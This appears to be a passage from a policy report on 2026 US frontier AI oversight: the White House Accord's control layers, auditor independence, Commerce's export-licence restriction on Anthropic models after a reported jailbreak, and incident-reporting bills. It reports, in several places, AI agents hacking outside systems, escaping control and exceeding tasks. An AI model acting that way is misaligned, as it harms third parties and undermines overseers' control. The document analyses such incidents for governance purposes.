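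The centres would be more independent of developers than of the government. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on fees from the companies they would assess. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them. A centre could catch a technical mistake in the benchmark, which is Liu's main concern, but it might be slower to challenge a decision its sponsor strongly favoured. Published criteria for trusted partners would be cheaper and quicker to introduce, and would partly address Conner's concern about favouritism.

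### The White House Accord

By September 2026 the administration was under pressure over AI agents that had broken into outside systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. On September 29 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Microsoft, which had accepted CAISI's tests in May, did not sign.

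The commitments fit on one page and at first had no dates. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Stan and The Jerusalem Post) reported that the companies agreed on a timetable with the Super Intelligence Force on December 3. The White House now lists SpaceX, xAI's parent company, in place of xAI.

| Layer | What each company should do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking | Publish a roadmap by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
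| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form it by December 31, 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other layers, receive their reports and ensure that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

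Anthropic's visa incident shows how the layers are meant to work together. A control on network traffic should have flagged the first application. If it failed, the internal team should have noticed the failure. An outside auditor who sampled the test records might have found the application before the model submitted more. The board committee would then have asked management why nobody had acted.

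The fourth layer matters because executives can ignore warnings. According to Duball, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had disregarded staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its agents hacked Hugging Face. An internal team might have raised the same concerns and been ignored too. Under the accord, such a team reports to independent directors, who can overrule the chief executive but are still responsible for the company's commercial success.

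Under the December timetable, companies must hire their auditors a month before they need even minimum standards for internal controls, so the auditors may at first have little to measure the controls against. An auditor could use January to help shape those standards, but would then be assessing its own advice. The companies "committed" to having the minimum standards in place, but made a weaker promise about the board committees, saying only that they "will aim" to have them meet.

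The signatories already disagree about what the accord is for. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it a start. Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump compared the document to a constitution and said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. The accord has no equivalent of the courts that normally enforce a constitution.

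The administration has still used the accord. In October the task force apparently relied on it when demanding that developers disclose incidents, although Mascellino's account of the four layers includes no duty to report to the government. Officials may therefore later cite a voluntary document to support demands that its signatories did not expect. The FTC could also get involved if a company falsely claims in public to be following the accord.

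### Who counts as an independent auditor?

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not specify who may conduct an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both keep their promise even if one hired a much more lenient auditor than the other. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in rigorous audits.

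She describes two ways an audit can mislead without anyone lying. An audit firm may assess controls it helped design. Or the developer may agree a narrow scope with the auditor, so that a favourable report omits the most serious risks and customers mistake it for an assessment of the whole system. For instance, a developer worried about hacking agents could commission an audit of its office network.

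Desai wants auditors to disclose their business ties to the developer before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods and have outsiders review the quality of their work. Their reports would state what they examined and what they left out. She also notes that few people have both kinds of expertise the work needs. Technical evaluators understand how models behave under attack, and professional auditors know how to test whether a company follows its own procedures.

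AIUC and the accountants' body AICPA announced a package that combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's data security, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Frequent testing suits AI better than an annual audit because a developer may replace a model several times a year. However, testing more often does not resolve the question of who is independent enough to do it.

Confidentiality is another weakness. Under the accord, auditors report to the board committee, which could keep a damaging finding from the public and from CAISI. An outsider who learned that a company had hired an auditor would not know what the auditor found.

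### A self-regulatory organisation

An industry body could write the missing standards. 高 reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, has proposed an independent organisation, backed by the industry and overseen by the federal government, to verify voluntary safety audits of frontier models. The accord also commits its signatories to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and these meetings could grow into such a body.

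American finance has long used this approach. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers. The industry funds it, but the law requires most brokers to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules. The authority can fine members or expel them, and an expelled broker generally cannot do business with the public.

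A similar body for AI could decide who is qualified to audit frontier developers, assign the auditors, and pay them from a common fund, so that a developer could not choose a lenient one. Because the industry would finance it, the body could afford specialists whom a government agency would struggle to hire. It could also update its tests as quickly as models change, whereas federal rulemaking often takes a year or more.

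The largest developers might run the body for their own benefit, choosing standards that are undemanding or too expensive for smaller rivals to meet. Desai similarly says that audits in general must remain affordable for small firms. Agreements between competitors on common conditions for releasing products could also raise antitrust problems. A federal overseer with power to reject the body's rules would reduce these risks, but it would need enough technical staff to recognise a weak rule.

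Walker's proposal, as reported, would verify audits that companies choose to undergo. A developer that expected a bad result could stay out, as Microsoft is outside the accord. The financial model works because Congress made membership a condition of doing business. Anthropic has gone further and asked for compulsory testing, independent evaluation and a government power to block deployment of high-risk models. Any general scheme of that kind would need a new statute.

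## Export licences for AI models

President Trump signed Order 14409, which disclaims any mandatory licensing of new AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models. The department relied on export law, which let it act without a new statute, a new rule or public notice. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The restriction lasted 18 days, and no court appears to have decided whether it was lawful.

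### The AI diffusion rule

The Biden administration had already tried to control exports of AI models through a published rule. In January 2025, during Biden's last week in office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI diffusion rule. It expanded licensing for advanced chip exports and, for the first time, put model weights on the list of controlled items. The control covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations whose developers kept the weights private. BIS would review licence applications for these weights with a presumption of denial, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

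The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* also set conditions for data centres abroad. Operators could apply for "validated end user" status, which let them receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment if they met security and reporting requirements. The bureau also told cloud providers to treat it as a warning sign if certain foreign companies wanted help training a model large enough for its weights to be controlled.

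Most of the diffusion rule's requirements were due to apply from May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would eventually replace it. The announcement did not repeal the rule, and a year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that it was still legally in effect. The GAO also found that the promise not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce had argued that it was only explaining how it would use its discretion.

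BIS sent a replacement for the diffusion rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS did not formally rescind the original rule until November 19, 2026.

A control on model weights was therefore still in the regulations when Commerce acted against Anthropic in June, but it would have been of little use because Anthropic's customers used the models over the internet and never received the weights. It is also unclear whether either model took more than 10^26 operations to train. To stop foreigners from using the models, Commerce had to treat access itself as an export.

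### How a letter can create a licence requirement

BIS issues the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export ordinarily means sending or taking an item out of the United States. The regulations also recognise a **deemed export**, which occurs when someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. If a laboratory in California shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats the designs as exported to India. US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons under this rule.

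Exporters normally check the product, destination and customer against published regulations to see whether they need a licence. BIS can also send a company a private **is-informed letter**, which immediately requires a licence for a particular export. BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and has often followed them with public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

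A company that ignores a letter risks the penalties in section 4819 of title 50 of the U.S. Code. A wilful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Without proving intent, Commerce can impose civil penalties of up to $300,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It can also take away a company's right to export.

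These sums could add up quickly for an online service. If Commerce counted each foreign customer as one violation, a developer that gave 10,000 of them access without a licence could face:

10,000 × $300,000 = $3 billion

The maximum fine for refusing to answer a survey under the Defense Production Act, by comparison, is $10,000.

### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The models have the same underlying capabilities, but Anthropic released Fable to the public with stronger safeguards and limited Mythos to selected users.

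A researcher at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reported a way around some of Fable's safeguards. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government. Anthropic and the government disagree about what the finding meant. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the technique could make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" for the controls, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

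Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the demonstration found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and that other public models could find them without any such technique. It conceded that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The government has not published its evaluation, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the flaw was.

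Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It barred the company from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's reporting. Bloomberg published the letter itself on June 16.

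Americans lost access to the models too because the letter restricted access by nationality. A website can block most visitors from abroad by their internet addresses, but it cannot detect that a user in Chicago holds a Canadian passport. The order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the flaw.

On June 26 Lutnick relaxed the controls on Mythos, so that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable remained offline. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list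 "at any time" and that it was unclear how Anthropic had resolved the original concerns.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic promised to give the government its frontier models for testing before release. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Bove notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and that the risk of another shutdown could have hindered the sale.

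### Kessler's testimony

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, defended the letter at a House hearing in July. He testified that it had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler said they do not have to approve an is-informed letter. The government can therefore impose a licence requirement with less internal scrutiny than it gives a company's licence application.

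Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had contacted the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this work belonged to CAISI, another part of the department.

If BIS bases such letters on CAISI's assessments, a developer that volunteers a model for testing may also be supplying evidence for restricting it. That could make developers less candid, although a developer that refuses testing may look more suspicious.

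### Is using a hosted model an export?

A Fable customer sends a prompt to a server and gets an answer back. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things Commerce might try to control in such a service.

| What Commerce controls | Who is affected | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Foreign staff who handle the weights, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Few, but the control does not reach ordinary users |
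| Certain outputs, such as working attack code | Foreign users who receive them | Commerce must link each output to an item it already controls |
| Any access to the model | Every foreign user | Commerce must show that using a service counts as an export |

Lutnick's letter named the models themselves and covered all access to them, which is the hardest position to defend. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS wrote in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 also treat remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if the provider transfers no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the BIS website in June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to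 Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Congress has also acted as if BIS lacked this power. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill was still pending when Lutnick sent his letter.

Commerce's best reply is that access to a model can reveal much more than access to ordinary software. In distillation, a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But the Harvard essay compares distillation to reverse engineering, in which a programmer reconstructs human-readable source code from the object code that a computer runs. Reverse engineering is possible but laborious, and the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner as a deemed export.

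There is also a practical argument for the government's position. A foreign hacker who gets working attack code from Fable does not need its weights. Reddie observes that the capability crosses the border while the technology stays in the United States. That is a good reason for Congress to update the law, but under the current law a customer's use of a service is not a release of technology.

The letter has other gaps. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick never identified that item. Anthropic could also have tried to invoke an exception for widely distributed software. Rozenshtein called the government's legal framework "facially plausible", but he wrote that the day before the letter became public.

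### The two legal grounds in the letter

Lutnick cited two sources of authority. One, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Such services would want a model that finds unknown software flaws. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports supported the concern, but the letter covered all foreigners, not only those connected to such services.

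Legion LegalTech, a US legal technology company, was among those affected by that breadth. It had built its platform on Fable and lost access because it employs developers who work from Canada, a close ally that is not on the provision's list of countries. The government could argue that only a worldwide control would work, because a Russian intelligence officer might open an account from Toronto under a false name. By that reasoning, however, the list would place no limit on what BIS does with online services.

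The other ground, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, fits the letter's worldwide scope better. It authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, including by informing a person that a licence is required. But Congress set out a process for identifying those technologies. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice steps they believed the statute required (U.S. House of Representatives, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Commerce does not appear to have published an answer. Kessler's testimony that other departments need not approve an is-informed letter may be right about section 744.22, but it does not establish what section 4817 requires.

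Other statutes would not have solved the problem. The Treasury already uses the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to restrict some cloud services as part of its sanctions on Russia, but the act does not let the president block "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

### What a court could review

Legion sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 and asked the judge to cancel the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and that no existing export classification covers access to a hosted model.

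The Administrative Procedure Act's judicial review provisions do not cover export controls, so Legion would have to show that Commerce had clearly exceeded its statutory authority or had violated the Constitution. Courts rarely uphold the first kind of claim, because it usually requires a breach of a specific statutory limit, not just a doubtful interpretation. Legion might therefore have a stronger case if Commerce skipped a step that section 4817 requires than if the dispute were over the meaning of "release", which BIS defined itself.

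The end of the restriction also made the case harder to pursue. Once Legion could use Fable again, the judge had no live order to cancel and could dismiss the suit as moot. Legion could reply that Commerce might reimpose the restriction, since Lutnick had reserved the right to adjust the controls. The court does not appear to have ruled on the order's legality. The government may therefore be able to avoid a judgment each time it uses such a letter by reaching a settlement within weeks.

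### Letters compared with rules

BIS often issues an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. This gives it an alternative to sending a private letter or spending a year or more on rulemaking. The rule it published in November 2026 on remote use of chips illustrates how these approaches differ.

| | June 12 letter | November interim final rule | Notice-and-comment rule |
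|---|---|---|---|
| When it takes effect | Immediately | On publication | Usually at least 30 days after the final text |
| Publicity | Private until Bloomberg obtained it | Published in full | Draft and final text published |
| Comments | None | For 60 days after taking effect | Before the final text |
| Who must comply | One company | Everyone within its terms | Everyone within its terms |
| Criteria | None given | Written into the rule | Written into the rule |
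| How it ends | Another letter | Another rule | Another rulemaking |

Speed is the main argument for a letter. Commerce acted three days after Anthropic announced the models. If the jailbreak could have helped people build cyber weapons, even a few weeks of public comment might have taken too long, and attackers could have learned how to use it from a detailed public explanation. A letter also lets the government restrict one model without burdening the rest of the industry.

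None of this explains why the government withheld its criteria from other developers after the emergency had passed. The four House members asked whether competing models had the same capability and whether Commerce had tested them against the same standard. Without an answer, OpenAI and Google cannot know which test results would lead to a letter. By using a letter, the government also avoids having to give Congress the advance notice required for an amendment to the export regulations.

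Customers face the same uncertainty. In August, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) warned that sudden interruptions from a "black-box" process could push companies and foreign governments towards Chinese models. It noted that the share price of one Chinese laboratory under US export restrictions had roughly doubled after the June suspension, but did not show that the suspension caused the rise.

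Lawmakers of both parties criticised the approach at Kessler's hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before funding more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

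### Other developers and the missing general rule

No other AI developer is publicly known to have received an is-informed letter about a model. The House members asked Lutnick whether he had sent any or planned to, and Rozenshtein wrote in June that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. But the letters are confidential, so the public might never learn of a company that received one and complied. OpenAI attributed its limited launch of GPT-5.6 in June to a government request, not a licence requirement.

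Officials have since used the Anthropic case as a warning. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers who do not use the voluntary process in Order 14409. In October Emil Michael, who leads the Super Intelligence Force's work on incident reporting, said the government would use export controls and other powers against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. These threats stretch the purpose of export law, because a developer's refusal to cooperate does not in itself show that a foreign military would get its model.

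BIS had apparently not proposed a general rule on access to models by December 2026. Its November rule deleted the diffusion rule's control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so the regulations no longer list weights as a separate controlled item.

The new rule does cover remote access to chips. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Because BIS attached this requirement mainly to the export or transfer of physical hardware, it had less need to claim that using a cloud service is an export. It could not control Anthropic's customers in the same way, because they receive no hardware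 from the company.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that make a model dangerous and publish a temporary control in a category reserved for items it has not yet classified. Developers would then know in advance which models need a licence. The control would still face the dispute over hosted access, and it would have to take effect before a developer published a model's weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) notes that a developer no longer controls the weights once it has published them, so a letter ordering it to cut off foreign users would come too late.

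## Proposals for one national reporting standard

Export controls let the government restrict a single model, but they do not create a general duty to report dangerous ones. As of December 2026, California has the only state law in force that requires frontier developers to report safety incidents. New York's and Illinois's requirements take effect in January. Several members of Congress want a federal duty, which would cover the states that have no such law, but they disagree about whether it should add to the states' laws or replace them.

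Replacing state law with federal law is called **preemption**. Congress can do it by statute because the Constitution puts federal law above state law. An agency can sometimes do it with a rule that Congress has authorised, but a president cannot do it by executive order alone.

### What three states require

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the free-market American Enterprise Institute (AEI), finds that all three states built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework describes how a developer looks for and guards against the most serious risks. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

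| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required |

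California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

According to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, California wrote its law to prevent catastrophes, which the law defines as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The law's list of reportable incidents is therefore narrow. Losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. That is largely why none of the escapes by AI agents in 2026 clearly qualified.

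SB 53 also lets a federal standard stand in for the state's own incident reporting rules. It works in three steps:

1. California's Office of Emergency Services designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. The federal standard does not have to send any reports to California.
2. A developer tells the office that it intends to follow the federal standard.
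3. As long as the developer does so, it also complies with California's reporting rules. If it breaks the federal standard, it violates California law.

Because guidance documents are eligible, California could attach a penalty to federal advice that is voluntary everywhere else. The October incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are a candidate because they define an incident more broadly than California does. The office would still have to decide whether they are as strict overall. The office does not appear to have designated any federal standard yet. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's implementation choices to affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

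### The December 2025 order and the FCC

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Attorney General to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging those laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

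The order also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and other communications networks, to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. The standard would preempt conflicting state laws. The FCC had 90 days to open the proceeding, starting when the Commerce Department published a list of onerous state laws.

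It is unclear how far the FCC has taken this. The order asked it only to consider a standard, and adopting a binding one would ordinarily require notice and comment.

The FCC's authority to set such a standard is doubtful. The Communications Act of 1934 covers communication by wire and radio, and a company that trains an AI model is not providing a communications service merely because customers reach the model over the internet. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the FCC cannot preempt state law in an area it has no power to regulate. In January 2025, another appeals court ruled that the FCC cannot regulate even broadband providers as common carriers, the category over which it has the most power.

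The FCC's best argument for overriding state AI laws is probably section 253 of the Communications Act, which lets it override state rules that prevent companies from offering telecommunications services. That section might cover a state law that stopped a telephone company from using AI to run its network, but it has no obvious connection to a law that makes Anthropic report a safety incident.

The order also led the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to propose a policy statement under which federal law could preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The FTC voted 2 to 0 on July 1, 2026, to seek comments on it. PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) explains that developers might face legal risk if they changed a model's outputs to comply with state law without clearly saying so. The Electronic Privacy Information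 Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the FTC is right, its theory hardly affects incident reporting, because a developer can file a report without changing any output.

The administration has had more success pressuring states. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's law, and the state replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled. EPIC said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

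### The main bills in Congress

Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the most ambitious proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on June 4, 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes it as a 269-page discussion draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. It would also have put CAISI in charge of the safety rules, according to Trahan's office (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could preempt several state laws, including all three on frontier developers.

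On July 23 the two sponsors introduced one part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill gives the leading role to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

| Bill | Who reports | To which agency | On what | Civil penalty | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Commerce, through the new under secretary | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours; large developers also summarise catastrophic risks regularly | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Introduced July 2026; under revision in November |
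| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers of models that Commerce selects | Commerce | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, within seven days | None announced | Introduced June 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Developers of advanced AI systems | Energy | Information for a mandatory evaluation | At least $1 million per day | Introduced September 2025 |

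Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, written by Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, discovering a dangerous capability would be enough to start the seven-day reporting period. The FRONTIER Act would also collect information about risks before an incident occurs, but through regular summaries from large developers and the reports developers publish with each new model. The Commerce Department would set the thresholds with developers and other experts, and would have 48 hours to pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

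Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill is the strictest of the three. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in the Energy Department's evaluation program, and officials could ask for the system's code, training data and weights. The administration reportedly considered mandatory reviews before settling on the voluntary ones in Order 14409. When Trump signed that order, Hawley supported it but said Congress should make "that sort of reporting and monitoring mandatory", according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

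A fourth proposal came in September from four senators, two from each party. Their bill would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*.

None of these bills appears to have passed either chamber. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats will control.

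### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would place more requirements on larger developers. Its dollar thresholds cover the previous 36 months, and each group would also have to meet the requirements for the groups above it in the table.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report incidents |
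| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework; register with Commerce; hire an outside auditor every year; normally report every three months on catastrophic risks from its internal use of models |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier, who reports at least every six months |

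The bill includes spending, so it would cover a well-funded laboratory that sells very little. California applies its strictest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The bill's compute threshold is the same as in Biden's revoked reporting scheme. Developers would have to add up the operations from every stage of training, a question BIS had left open. But most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below that threshold. A company that had trained one larger model would count as a frontier developer, but it would have to report only incidents involving models above the threshold. Commerce could not correct this by rule, because the bill lets the under secretary raise the threshold but not lower it.

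The one-way adjustment protects small developers as computing gets cheaper. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition of "frontier" would burden relatively benign models. But as algorithms improve, more dangerous models could fall below the threshold.

But its definition of an incident is broader than California's. Stolen model weights or a loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would have had a much clearer duty to report the Hugging Face attack, provided the model was above the threshold. The visa applications are a harder case because the bill does not define "loss of control". Anthropic's model went beyond its task, but the company could argue that it was able to stop the model at any time.

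The 72 hours would begin when a developer learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. A report filed ten days late could cost up to:

10 × $1 million = $10 million

The annual auditor would check whether a large developer follows its own framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The White House accord contains no such conditions. The licensed verifier would have the harder job of judging whether a very large developer's precautions are good enough, which the bill defines as ensuring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree about how to weigh a useful product against a tiny chance of mass deaths. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade association CCIA, said lawmakers should first define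 what an audit measures (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

The verifier could lose its licence for poor work, but the bill would shield it from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. This protection might persuade more firms to enter a risky new business, but it would also leave Commerce as the main check on lenient verifiers.

The act would also give the Secretary of Commerce emergency power to suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing and then go to court. When Commerce restricted Anthropic's models in June, it gave no public reasons and offered no comparable process. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the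 emergency power would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. They could presumably still use export controls if they gave another reason, such as the risk that a foreign military would obtain the model.

### Disclosing how AI builds AI

In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that developers disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The group released its framework while the Super Intelligence Force was still working out how the government should deal with developers. No bill appears to have adopted the framework.

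An incident report would not show how much of a company's research is automated. A company that hands most of its research to its own models may advance much faster than the government expects, and its staff may check less of the work, without any incident it would have to report. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to requiring this information, through quarterly summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use. However, a company that saw no such risk could write a short summary and leave out how much of its research was automated.

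The information would be hard to measure. The share of code that AI writes is easy to count, for example, but it is weak evidence of who chose the experiments or interpreted the results. Developers would also resist publishing details that could help a rival, so a confidential report to Commerce seems more realistic than a public one.

### Should a federal standard replace state law?

Obernolte and Trahan originally presented the FRONTIER Act as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for incident reporting, outside audits and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's July summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, although the word "new" might seem to spare existing laws. States would keep their general laws, their protections for children and their rules for businesses that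 use AI.

Supporters of a national standard worry about the cost of complying with many different state laws. Schruers argued that inconsistent requirements burden smaller businesses most and might lead some services to leave a state. An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation points out that a developer cannot afford to train a separate model for each state, so any state that regulates training in effect regulates it for the whole country.

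That argument is strong against state rules on how to build a model, but much weaker against reporting rules. A developer can send the same incident report to several offices, and the three state laws already resemble one another. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks that extends to bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a survey of state AI laws from 2023 to 2025, also found growing agreement.

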